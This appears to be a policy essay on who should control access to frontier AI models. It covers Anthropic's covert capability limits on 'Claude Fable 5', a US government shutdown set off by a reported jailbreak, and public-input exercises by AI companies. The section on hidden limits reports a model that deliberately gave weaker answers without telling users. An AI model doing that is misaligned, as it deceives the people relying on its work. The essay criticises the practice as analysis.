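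Even then, as with Meta's Oversight Board, the reviewer would be applying the company's criteria. Somebody would still have to decide whether a firm should lose access because of its government, or whether American officials should have a say in who may test a French power grid. Publishing the rules is useful because it makes the company's answers to those questions easier to predict and criticise, but it does not justify leaving those questions to the company.

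## Claude Fable 5: undisclosed limits, then a government order

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, its first Mythos-class model for the general public. Fable 5 was the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic gave only to a few Glasswing partners, but with much stronger safeguards. One safeguard worked without users knowing, and Anthropic ended the secrecy after a day of criticism. On 12 June the US government barred foreign nationals from both models and Anthropic shut them down worldwide, surprising the people affected.

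### Limits that users could not see

Users of Fable 5 could normally tell when a safeguard affected them. If it stopped a request about cyber security or biology, a less powerful model answered instead and the user saw a notice. Fable 5 still answered requests about advanced AI development, such as building the infrastructure that trains large models, but Anthropic deliberately weakened its help and showed no notice, as Goldman reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic disclosed the practice in one paragraph of the model's 319-page system card, which described it as "not visible to the user".

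Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Its terms of service forbid customers from using its models to build competing AI systems, and it argued that enforcing this through safeguards "avoids accelerating the actors most willing to violate these terms".

Criticism began within hours, some of it from AI safety experts who usually side with the company. Nathan Lambert, who researches open models, called the hidden loss of access "appalling". Dean Ball, a former White House technology adviser, wrote that the "secret sabotage" strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolies. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast.ai objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier AI research while hindering everyone else. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, Howard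 proposed that the company with the top model should agree not to use it for that research, and that others should have access.

On 10 June Anthropic apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff". It said that flagged requests would now go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and that users would see the switch. Developers who connect their own software to Fable 5 would receive a reason for each refusal. Anthropic kept the limits, citing its terms of service and the national security risk of Claude helping foreign adversaries improve their chips.

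### Why notice matters

Anthropic published the rule, and critics found it within hours, but the company did not tell users when it applied the rule to them. A researcher who received a poor answer could not tell whether Fable 5 had misunderstood the question or Anthropic had weakened the answer on purpose, so they had no reason to report a mistake by the safeguards or try a competitor's model. An appeals process would not have helped, because researchers did not know there was a decision to appeal.

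Hidden limits also do harm that a refusal does not. An engineer who is refused can look for help elsewhere, but one who trusts a deliberately weakened answer may spend weeks building on it. Hidden limits also cast doubt on far more than 0.03% of requests, because anyone who gets a disappointing answer on a related subject may wonder whether the company weakened it on purpose. In Mayer and colleagues' terms, this damages belief in a company's integrity, even among people who think it is competent and right about the danger.

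Secrecy was meant to make the safeguards harder to evade, since rule-breakers can learn from visible refusals which requests to reword and keep trying until one gets through. But Anthropic had accepted that risk for cyber security and biology, where misuse can injure people directly, so it is hard to see why AI research needed more secrecy. The company also had a commercial interest, since the people affected included its competitors. A company may normally refuse to help a competitor, but it is not entitled to pretend to help while deliberately doing a worse job.

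Anthropic's quick reversal counts in its favour, but it took public pressure from well-known researchers, which came a little over a week after the company had filed for a stock market listing. Users with smaller audiences might have waited much longer for the same change.

### An executive order without compulsion

The US government was meanwhile setting up its own role in access decisions. In the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order of 2 June, President Trump gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for models with advanced cyber capabilities. It was to work as follows:

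1. The director of the NSA decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified benchmarking process.
2. Developers may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.
3. Developers and the government together select the trusted partners that get early access.

Joint selection would give the government a formal share in decisions like those Anthropic had made about Glasswing. Trump also told the Department of Homeland Security to make cyber security tools, including covered models where appropriate, easier to get for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, few of which could meet a standard based on protecting 100 million people.

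Participation was voluntary, and Trump specified that nothing in the order's section on frontier models authorised mandatory licensing of their release. The White House had invited AI executives to a signing ceremony in late May, but the plan collapsed after a few last-minute calls, as Frazier and Rozenshtein describe in *AI Governance by Phone Call* (2026). The order Trump eventually signed was nearly identical to the shelved draft, according to Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026).

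### From a phone call to a shutdown

Days after the release, researchers at Amazon found a jailbreak, a way to get around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, told Anthropic about it. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak on 11 June during a call with White House officials about something else, and that they encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) reports that at least five other companies called senior officials.

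The following evening Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to get a licence before giving either model to any "foreign person" anywhere. Violations carried criminal and civil penalties (the letter is quoted in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026)). The rule covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had disabled both models for everyone.

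Lutnick cited legal powers but did not explain the danger. In Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that day, the company could say only that it understood the order to concern a jailbreak. Officials gave their reasons later, in social media posts and anonymous comments to journalists.

The order rested on two legal provisions, which the law firm Mayer Brown sets out in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The department's own regulations let it require a particular company to get a licence for specific exports if there is an unacceptable risk that they will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

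Both provisions existed before 2026, but the department had never used them like this or treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it had said that using cloud software remotely, without receiving the code or technology behind it, does not count as an export. A bill before Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that its sponsors thought the department lacked it. The rule on military intelligence concerns particular countries, but Lutnick's order covered foreigners from every country, including allies.

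An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, arguing partly that it exceeded the government's authority. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, told Herrera and Nolan that the order was on "very shaky legal ground".

### Two accounts of the same day

Government officials blamed Anthropic for forcing them to act. "They screwed us", one said in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), and another accused the company of recklessness in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Anthropic and people close to it disputed most of this account.

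| | Government account | Anthropic's account |
|---|---|---|
| Before release | Officials told Anthropic that Fable 5 would be the first test of the executive order | Anthropic told the government about the release several times and received explicit approval |
| Warning | Officials tried for up to a day to get a voluntary withdrawal | The first call gave Anthropic 90 minutes and no details |
| Response | Chief executive Dario Amodei refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model | Anthropic never refused to fix anything |
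| Danger | The jailbreak opened up dangerous cyber capabilities | The jailbreak revealed minor flaws that other public models could also find |

The claim that Amodei refused comes from the White House adviser David Sacks, whose account appears in Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026). Anthropic said in its statement of 12 June that a narrow jailbreak was no reason to recall a model, which fits part of his account, but declining to recall a model is different from refusing to repair it. The estimate of a day comes from a Politico report summarised in NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act Against Anthropic's AI*. Even a day is very little time to settle a technical disagreement.

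Anthropic has the better evidence on how serious the jailbreak was, though it supplied most of that evidence itself. Anthropic reports in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several less capable models, including one from China, reproduced what Fable 5 had done. It adds that researchers in the Commerce Department's own AI testing centre considered Fable 5's safeguards extraordinarily strong before and after the repair. Katie Moussouris, a security executive to whom Anthropic showed the Amazon report, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents.

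Still, officials could reasonably worry that a jailbreak might reveal more than it had so far. Anthropic trained a new filter within about two weeks, which it says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. That speed lends some support to the complaint that the company could have acted sooner. However, the new filter wrongly blocks routine programming requests more often.

A jailbreak alone does not explain why the order singled out foreigners, since an American criminal could use one just as easily. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* indicates that the government was also worried about China. Herrera and Nolan, citing the Washington Post, report that officials had approved 111 organisations for Mythos and that Anthropic then told them it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that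 officials suspected of having Chinese ties. A source close to Anthropic said it cut off a global telecommunications company at the government's request. The South Korean company reportedly involved denied having Chinese ties. The NSA was already pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

If officials mainly feared Chinese access, a licence for foreign users makes more sense, but a worldwide one was still far broader than the problem.

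### Access returns in stages

On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans in the House of Representatives sent Lutnick a letter, which Rep. Liccardo's office published as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”* (2026). They asked what evidence the department had and whether other public models had the same capability. They also asked whether Anthropic had received the facts and a chance to fix the problem, and what the company would have to do to get the order lifted. Under a fair procedure, the department would have answered most of these questions before the order took effect.

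On 26 June, Lutnick partly relented and allowed more than 100 US institutions, including major companies and government agencies, to use Mythos 5, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). The institutions' foreign employees could use it too, as could Anthropic's. Fable 5 remained unavailable. Lutnick's letter said he could change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

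This access decision was much like Anthropic's first selection for Glasswing, but with a different decision-maker. In both cases, a short list of American organisations got access first, and outsiders had no published criteria to explain why some organisations were chosen over others. Lutnick's power to revise the list resembles the "sole discretion" that Anthropic claims over its access programme.

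On the same day, OpenAI released its new model, GPT-5.6, only to vetted partners at the government's request, the German broadcaster DW reports. OpenAI described this as a short-term step. The request suggests that officials were concerned about powerful models from more than one company, which matters for judging the order against Anthropic.

The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the shutdown. Lutnick wrote that the government had worked to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Mythos 5 was back only for the approved American organisations, and Anthropic was still working with the government on access for the rest of Glasswing, including its foreign members.

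Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside government testers, computing power for government research, and prompt warnings about serious jailbreaks. These promises were voluntary, but the company had just seen what could happen without the government's goodwill. It was preparing to sell shares, and Bove points out that investors would worry that the government could switch off the company's models.

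### Whom the public would let decide

Verasight surveyed 1,690 US adults in June, during this dispute. Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) gives the fieldwork dates as 18 to 29 June, but its *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) gives only 18 and 19 June. If the longer dates are right, some people may have answered after Lutnick began to relent.

| Question | Government | Company | Neither |
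|---|---|---|---|
| Who should generally have the final say when the government and AI companies disagree about safety? | 49% | 15% | 35% not sure |
| Who do you trust more to judge whether this model is safe? | 30% | 14% (Anthropic) | 56% not familiar enough to have an opinion |

The government fell short of a majority on both questions because so many people did not choose a side. Among those who did, about three-quarters would give the government the final say, and about two-thirds trusted it more than Anthropic. Many people evidently had a view about who should decide in general but not about Fable 5.

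Support for giving the government the final say was almost the same among Democrats (53%) and Republicans (52%). Both figures are above the average, so support must have been lower among people outside the two parties. The parties differed more on the actual dispute, where Republicans trusted the government over Anthropic by 38% to 9%. Democrats also trusted the government more than Anthropic, according to Verasight. In Change Research's March poll, Democrats had sided overwhelmingly with Anthropic against Hegseth, so party loyalty cannot explain both results.

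One possible explanation is that people side with whoever wants the stricter limit. In the Pentagon dispute, Anthropic wanted to restrict how the government used Claude, while in June the government wanted to restrict what Anthropic could sell. People who want caution could support both restrictions without having a settled view about whether companies or governments should control access. This is only a hypothesis, because the two polls used different samples and very different questions. But it fits Verasight's other results, in which 89% supported independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment and about 80% would let the federal government block a system "found to pose a risk".

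That last phrase assumes the point that Anthropic and the government disputed. Someone who would let officials block a model known to be dangerous might not let them block one because of a disputed report. Verasight's question about the final say also didn't offer an independent body as an answer, although the support for independent review suggests that many people would have liked that option.

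Anthropic could not conclude from the survey that the public would take its side simply because the government had behaved badly. When asked about the regulations that AI companies propose for themselves, 43% of respondents thought the proposals were mainly meant to benefit the companies, and 9% thought they were mainly meant to protect the public. Another 15% saw both motives equally, and 33% did not know enough to say.

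Americans don't have much confidence in the government either. CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* reports that about two-thirds of the 2,064 adults YouGov surveyed from 13 to 15 May thought government policy would probably or certainly fail to ensure that people use AI appropriately. Most Democrats and independents shared this doubt, while Republicans were divided. Large majorities also thought AI companies were encouraging AI use to gain power for themselves.

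The CBS poll came before the executive order and the shutdown, and its word "appropriately" covers much more than access to dangerous capabilities. Its result is still compatible with Verasight's, because people can want government control without trusting the government, as the Anthropic Public Record also found.

### Did the government have a better right to decide?

The main argument for the government's legitimacy is democratic. Voters elected Trump, who chose Lutnick, and Lutnick relied on a law passed by Congress. Voters can replace the administration and legislators can rewrite the law, but the public has no comparable power over Amodei. In Scharpf's terms, the government had a claim to input legitimacy that no AI company could match.

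The government also does not sell Claude, while Anthropic stood to lose money every day that its best model was unavailable and so had a reason to play down a jailbreak. In Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle*, Connor Leahy of the campaign group ControlAI argues that the referee should not also play for one of the teams. Officials may also know things about foreign hackers that a company does not. Anthropic itself accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models, as long as the process is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

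People could also challenge the government's decision. A customer went to court, and members of Congress demanded an explanation within a week. An organisation that Anthropic had left out of Glasswing had no comparable way to challenge its exclusion.

However, public office gives an official the right to decide only within the powers the law grants. If Lutnick stretched the export laws to cover something Congress had not put under his control, he could not fully rely on Congress's authority. The members of Congress who wrote to him asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process in the 2018 act and, if not, why it thought it could skip it. Trump had also just told developers that a new framework would be voluntary. The order against Anthropic did not formally contradict this, because Lutnick used a different law and the executive order left existing powers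 intact. But a developer who read the executive order on 2 June could not have expected a compulsory licence ten days later.

The government can reply that emergencies do not allow for long consultations. If Fable 5 had really given its users the full cyber abilities of Mythos 5, a month of public comment would have been reckless. That could justify acting first and explaining later, but not sending a letter that never described the danger, because Anthropic already had the model and could hardly have misused the explanation. Officials could also have held a prompt hearing afterwards, with an independent technical expert and a clear test for restoring access. Instead there were daily private talks and a gradual reversal, and Axios could not establish exactly how Anthropic had resolved the government's concerns.

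The executive order makes similar secrecy permanent. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, contrasts the order's classified threshold with the EU's AI Act, which states publicly when officials can demand information about a model or evaluate it. A government has some reason to hide the details of a cyber test, since attackers might learn from them what to look for, but it has less reason to hide the rules about who applies the test and how a developer can contest the result.

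The Trump administration's history with Anthropic made the secrecy worse. In the spring, it had blacklisted the company for refusing to lift limits on military use. A White House official told Axios that the two disputes were completely unrelated, and the government's request to OpenAI later in June partly supports this. An official also said that other models did not raise the same concern because they had not reached the standard set by Mythos. But other people close to the administration complained about Anthropic's communication and its choice of a security expert whom officials saw as a "radical Democrat". One said the solution might be an "attitude fix". A company's attitude has no bearing on whether its model is dangerous, but outsiders cannot tell how much it influenced a decision when officials do not publish their reasons.

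The decision also started with privileged access to officials. Jassy raised a concern with the White House on a call about another subject, and within about a day the government had cut off millions of users from a product made by a company that Amazon both competes with and has invested in. Amazon may well have acted responsibly, but an independent researcher who had found the same jailbreak, or evidence that it was harmless, would have struggled to reach the Treasury secretary.

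It is also unclear whether the order made anyone safer. Fable 5 came back with a stronger filter, which is an improvement if the jailbreak was dangerous. In the meantime, people who used the models to repair software lost access to them. Adam Gleave of the research organisation FAR.AI told Axios that "you're only as safe as the least safe model on the market", and other models with some of the same abilities stayed available.

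On balance, the government was a more legitimate body than Anthropic to decide whether Americans could use a dangerous model, but it used a less legitimate process than it could have. The decision came from elected leaders, but they gave almost no notice, few reasons and no independent hearing, which weakened what Schmidt calls throughput legitimacy. Their election counts for much less if the order was partly a way to discipline an awkward company than if it was a temporary response to a real emergency, because voters do not authorise officials to use public powers in private quarrels.

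### Users without a vote

The arguments based on elections do not help a user in Paris or Toronto. The order applied to foreigners because of their nationality, not anything they had done. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) points out that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning or contractual remedy.

The order cut off ENISA, an EU agency that Anthropic had invited to use Mythos at the start of June. The invitation had not yet led to access, so ENISA probably lost the chance to use the model rather than a tool it already relied on. Some early American partners, including Cisco and the security company Dragos, kept an earlier preview version (Constantin, 2026, *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*). An agency that helps defend Europe therefore had less access than private American companies, for reasons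 unrelated to its competence.

The June order put Canadians and Chinese intelligence officers under the same licence requirement. Governments do owe a special duty to their own citizens, and export controls have always treated foreigners differently. Few people would expect Washington to give Chinese military hackers the same access as a hospital in Ohio. But that argument supports restrictions on particular countries or organisations, rather than on all foreigners. One objection, quoted with Schneider's *Emergency Pod* (2026), was that Canadians could not use the models while loopholes still let the chips that produce them go to China.

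When a government rather than a company decides who gets access, foreign users may be able to seek it through diplomacy, since France or Canada can bargain with Washington in a way that a French bank cannot bargain with a company that refuses to serve it. Diplomacy did little for them in June. European leaders met Trump and Amodei at the G7 summit in France the week after the shutdown, but RUSI reports that they did not discuss the order and that the meeting produced nothing conclusive.

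The order also gives other countries a reason to avoid American models. RUSI expects some to try to build their own and others to rely more on models with published weights, several of the most popular of which are Chinese. The order was meant to contain a dangerous capability, but it could lead foreign users to models outside US control.

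## Public input exercises run by AI companies

Neither Anthropic nor the US government asked the public before deciding who could use Claude Fable 5. AI companies have asked the public about other matters, mainly how a chatbot should behave, in exercises ranging from online votes to weekend-long discussions. None of these exercises has bound the company behind it, and no company appears to have held one about access decisions.

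### Surveys, consultations and binding processes

*Big Tech-driven deliberative projects* (Malkin and Alnemr, 2024) compares projects based on deliberative democracy, which Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had all commissioned by 2024. Such projects can give the public very different amounts of power. A survey, such as the Anthropic Public Record, measures what people think, and whoever runs it owes them no response. In a consultation, an organisation asks for views on a decision it has yet to make, and people can reasonably expect it to explain what it did with those views. In a binding process, the organisation promises beforehand to carry out the result, perhaps within stated limits. Meta made a similar promise about its Oversight Board's rulings on individual posts, though the Board's members are not the public.

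How carefully participants think about the question does not determine whether their answer binds the company. If people spend a weekend questioning experts but the company remains free to ignore their conclusions, it has only consulted them. Even a quick online vote would be binding if the company had promised to follow the result.

### Anthropic's public constitution

Anthropic trains Claude partly through Constitutional AI, a method in which a model learns to prefer answers that fit a written set of principles, its constitution. Anthropic chose the principles itself, drawing on sources such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. In 2023, the company and the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that works on public participation in technology, tested using principles supplied by members of the public instead.

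For *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,002 American adults through a survey company, aiming to match the population on age, gender, income and geography. The company's tools could not balance the sample by race. The researchers also screened out people unfamiliar with generative AI, because a trial without this filter had produced poor data.

Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) quotes the invitation, "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" Participants used Polis, an open-source website, to vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements. After voting on 30 statements, they could add their own. Huang and colleagues wrote 21 statements to start. Participants contributed 1,127 and cast 38,252 votes, and 275 statements remained after moderators removed duplicates, nonsense, and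 offensive or irrelevant entries.

Polis looks for statements that people with different opinions share. It first places participants on a two-dimensional map according to their votes, so that people who vote alike are close together. It then divides the map into clusters. In this case it found two opinion groups, one nearly twice as large as the other. Each statement receives a score called group-aware consensus, which multiplies together the estimated probabilities that a random member of each group agrees with it:

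Score = (probability of agreement in group A) × (probability of agreement in group B)

Suppose everyone in the larger group agrees with a statement, but only 65% of the smaller group does. About 88% of all participants agree, but the score is 1.00 × 0.65 = 0.65. A second statement, which 86% of each group supports, scores 0.86 × 0.86 = 0.74. The second ranks higher, even though slightly fewer people agree with it overall, because support is high in both groups.

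Huang and colleagues selected statements from the highest score down until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's own constitution. This put the cut-off at about 0.72, so only the second of the two example statements would have qualified. They then merged similar statements by hand and reworded them as instructions to the model.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that this process still involves a kind of majority rule. The scoring avoids this problem only for minorities large and distinctive enough to form their own cluster. If a religious minority made up 5% of each group and unanimously rejected a statement that everyone else supported, the statement would still score 0.90.

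Disagreement was rare. For the median statement, the share of participants who agreed and the share who disagreed were 75 percentage points apart. People evidently agree on a good deal about how a chatbot should talk to them, but that is weak evidence that the method could settle a divisive question such as which countries' banks should get a hacking tool first.

About half of the concepts in the public constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public version put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities. Huang and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The models performed about equally on language and mathematics, but the one with the public constitution showed less social bias in all nine areas tested. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained why the landing was real, while the other model refused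 to answer.

Huang and colleagues had no direct way to measure whether a model followed its constitution, and *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet investigated how closely such a model follows a particular principle. Participants could therefore see their words in the constitution without knowing how much those words affected the model's behavior.

The public model was an experiment, but in 2024 Anthropic added one principle from the exercise, about respecting disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. Anthropic had not promised participants more than this, and it alone chose which of their principles to keep.

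### OpenAI's grants and collective alignment

OpenAI began in May 2023 by offering ten grants of $100,000 to outside teams to design and test democratic ways of setting rules for AI. Each team had to involve at least 500 people and publish its findings by October. Nearly 1,000 applicants from 113 countries competed, and a committee of OpenAI employees and outside experts chose the winners.

OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023) described the experiments it would fund with grants as "not (at least for now) intended to be binding". It also limited them to model behaviour, which OpenAI could test by comparing different versions of a model. But the same announcement said that decisions about deploying the most powerful systems "must have strong public oversight". Deciding who may use a system is part of deploying it, so OpenAI had endorsed public oversight for a kind of decision that the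 experiments did not cover.

The teams combined people's answers in different ways. One gave participants tokens to spread across statements to show how strongly they felt. Another, called Collective Dialogues, looked for policies that would appeal across political divides. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) reports that every guideline this team produced with American participants had more than 72% support among Democrats, independents and Republicans alike, even on vaccine information. But in each session a small group felt strongly that it was wrong to stop AI assistants from answering certain questions, whatever the reason, and the majority outvoted them. An exercise about access would probably meet the same objection from people who think everyone should have the best security tools.

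In January 2024, OpenAI announced a "Collective Alignment" team to build public input into its models. By February 2025 the company was running pilot studies with around 1,000 people, and it published the results that August in *Collective alignment* (2025). The participants were in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States, and all had to be able to read English.

OpenAI did not ask participants to read its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. It turned their preferences into proposed changes in several steps:

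1. Each participant reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts for which the best response is a matter of opinion. They ranked four possible responses to each and explained their choices.
2. An AI model ranked the same responses according to the Spec.
3. Researchers and an automated system looked for patterns in the disagreements and drafted changes to the Spec.
4. OpenAI's internal reviewers decided what to do with the drafts.

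Participants and the AI model agreed about 80% of the time. If OpenAI compared responses in pairs, as its discussion of the study's limits suggests, random rankings would have agreed half the time. OpenAI had also trained the model on data about human preferences, which may have brought its rankings closer to the participants' than the text of the Spec alone would have. Participants and the model disagreed most about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

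OpenAI adopted some proposals, deferred others and rejected others on grounds of principle or feasibility. It published the data and described the changes it had made and rejected. The consultation's weakness is that someone who ranked four responses to a question about politics did not necessarily want the general rule that a researcher inferred from the ranking. OpenAI never asked participants whether the final proposals matched their views. It acknowledged that a process with many automated parts "may not offer enough legitimacy".

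OpenAI also said it was less likely to adopt changes to the highest-ranking rules in the Spec. Those probably include the rules on dangerous capabilities, so public input probably had the least influence on the part of the Spec most relevant to access decisions. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says the company is still investing in collective alignment.

### Meta's Community Forums

Meta has run the largest exercises. After a pilot on climate misinformation, its first full Community Forum brought together more than 6,000 people from 32 countries to discuss bullying and harassment in virtual reality. Meta then turned to AI. Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab has helped run the forums using Deliberative Polling. Participants answer a questionnaire, read briefing materials that an advisory committee has checked, discuss proposals in small groups by video, and question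 a panel of experts. Then they answer the questionnaire again. A control group answers the questionnaire both times without taking part in the discussions.

In October 2023, 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed how chatbots should treat their users. Chang, Ciesla and colleagues (2024) report in *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* that Meta chose the four countries, all of which have many Meta users. YouGov interviewed 16,344 people, about one in ten of whom took part. YouGov weighted the results to match each country's population on characteristics such as age, gender and education, but people willing to spend a weekend discussing chatbots may still differ from the rest of the population in other ways.

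The control group helps separate the forum's effect from other changes. For example, Americans rated the idea that chatbots should use people's past conversations even without informing them. On a scale from 0 to 10, the average rating fell from 5.11 to 4.15 among participants and from 5.14 to 4.77 in the control group, which had no discussions. Subtracting the second drop from the first leaves an effect of about 0.6 points, so more than a third of the change among participants would probably have happened without the forum.

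Chang and colleagues made 36 of these comparisons in each country. The forum had a statistically significant effect in 4 of them in the United States, 7 in Brazil, 8 in Germany and 11 in Spain. That is 30 out of 144, compared with about seven expected by chance. Deliberation changed people's minds, but on most proposals the average rating did not move detectably compared with the control group's.

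In Meta's *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI*, Broxmeyer (2024) writes that participants' perspectives changed by as much as 20.5% on some questions. Chang and colleagues give the same figure for the largest improvement on a knowledge question, so Meta may have presented a gain in knowledge as a change in opinion.

Broxmeyer did not name any product or policy change resulting from the forum. Meta's teams were reviewing the findings, which could "inform our long-term approaches". A Meta representative told Democracy Technologies that the company was still working out how best to bring such input into its system, but said its commitment was "very real". Meta has promised periodic updates on how each forum affects its decisions.

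Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis [April 2025]* (2025) covers an October 2024 forum about AI agents, which carry out tasks for their users. In November 2025 Meta joined Microsoft, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and the AI developer Cohere in a forum on the same subject with 503 people in the United States and India. According to Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*, participants were comfortable with agents doing repetitive or low-risk tasks and wary of medical and financial ones. They were more open to risky tasks if the user had to approve the final step.

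Having six companies take part makes it harder for any one to shape the agenda around its own product. Outside groups, including the Collective Intelligence Project, checked the briefing materials for balance. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* mentions plans for another forum in 2026 with more companies. But neither account includes a commitment by any company to act on the results. OpenAI and Anthropic, which run the main cyber access programmes, were not among the six.

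### Who should set the rules for AI glasses

Meta's November 2025 forum on AI wearables, such as glasses that can record and interpret what the wearer sees, came closest of the company exercises to asking about authority. *2025 Community Forum on Wearables* lists "Who should decide the rules or norms that govern this technology?" among its guiding questions. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) reports the answers of 319 American participants, who rated each possible decision-maker separately. The table shows their views on using the glasses in public.

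| Who should decide | Support before | Support after | Oppose after |
|---|---|---|---|
| People themselves, following social norms | 59% | 68% | 18% |
| Governments | 32% | 39% | 46% |
| Nobody: there should be no rules | 36% | 24% | 65% |
| Companies | 23% | 24% | 63% |
| The AI assistant in the glasses | 22% | 20% | 66% |

In this setting, discussion barely increased support for the companies. Support for individuals and governments rose, but much of the increase came from people who had been unsure, and neither average rating changed by more than chance could explain. The one clear change was a fall in support for having no rules.

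For glasses worn at work or school, 80% wanted the workplace or school to decide. Participants seem to have given authority to whoever is responsible for the place where someone wears the glasses. That principle is hard to apply to a model that finds software flaws, because a user in one country can attack a hospital in another. Letting people decide for themselves, the most popular answer for glasses in public, would amount to open release of such a model.

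A company can sponsor an exercise and get an unwelcome answer. Meta makes AI glasses, and a large majority of participants in the exercise it sponsored rejected the idea that companies should set the rules for using them in public.

### How access stayed off the agenda

The public has had no say in access decisions largely because of the questions the companies chose to ask. One topic OpenAI suggested to its grant teams was the categories of content that developers should limit or refuse, and the criteria for doing so. A team could have discussed safeguards for ordinary users under that topic, but it did not cover who should be exempt from those safeguards.

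Anthropic's exercise looks more open, since participants could write their own statements. But the moderators removed suggestions that a constitution could not put into practice, such as having the AI report illegal activity. They would presumably have had to remove a sensible statement like "Small hospitals should get the security tools before big banks" too, because it is about what Anthropic should do rather than how a chatbot should answer.

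The choice of participants can also limit whose views an exercise gathers. Excluding people who knew nothing about generative AI was reasonable for a vote on how a chatbot should behave, but in an exercise about access it would leave out some of the people with most at stake. A hospital patient who has never heard of Claude can still be harmed if someone uses it to attack the hospital. Choosing countries by their number of users would cause a similar problem.

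Companies do not have to set the agenda. In October 2025 the Stanford lab held a separate deliberation about proposals in Colorado's law on AI systems that make decisions about consumers. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* reports that 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado took part. The deliberation also used control groups. Participants discussed an actual law rather than a company's product, which suggests that the method could also be used for proposed rules on access to dangerous AI capabilities.

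The Collective Intelligence Project claims some influence closer to decisions about who gets access. Its *Democracy and AI* reports that the project's evaluations affected model tuning, safety decisions and release planning in 2025. Release planning can include deciding who gets a model first. But this is the organisation's own account, and informing a company's plans is much less than having a say in them.

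### What participants learn, and whether their views last

One objection to asking the public is that most people know too little about AI. The forums provide mixed evidence on this. In the wearables forum, the share of Americans who could identify an accurate description of frontier AI (the most advanced models) rose from 51% to 79%, and the share who knew what it means for a language model to hallucinate (to state falsehoods as fact) rose from 38% to 55%. But the share who knew how AI models learn rose only from 40% to 47%, and the share who knew what kind of data language models use rose only from 12% to 13%. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab concluded that deliberation clarified definitions without necessarily improving people's understanding of how AI works.

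These results would be a serious problem if a panel had to judge whether a jailbreak was dangerous, but they matter less for many other parts of an access decision. People can consider whether a national cyber agency should get access before a large cloud company, or whether a refused researcher deserves an appeal, without knowing how a model learns. They would need to understand what the model lets an attacker do and how often vetting decisions are wrong. No company forum has tested whether a lay panel can learn that in a weekend, and a developer might have to keep some of the evidence secret.

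The evidence is less clear on whether considered views last. The forums' second questionnaire followed the discussions, so it cannot show what people thought months later. Many of OpenAI's grant teams found that opinions changed often, even from one day to the next. OpenAI suggested looking for more fundamental values that are harder to change, or repeating the exercise often enough to notice when views shift. Participants in the Collective Dialogues sessions also seem to have expected change, since 85% on average supported a clause calling for regular updates to the rules.

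Deliberation can also change many people's minds without changing the average opinion. Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Polarization*, distinguish deliberation that changes who agrees with whom from deliberation that shifts everyone's views in parallel. If a hundred people switched from supporting company control to opposing it and another hundred did the reverse, the average would not change.

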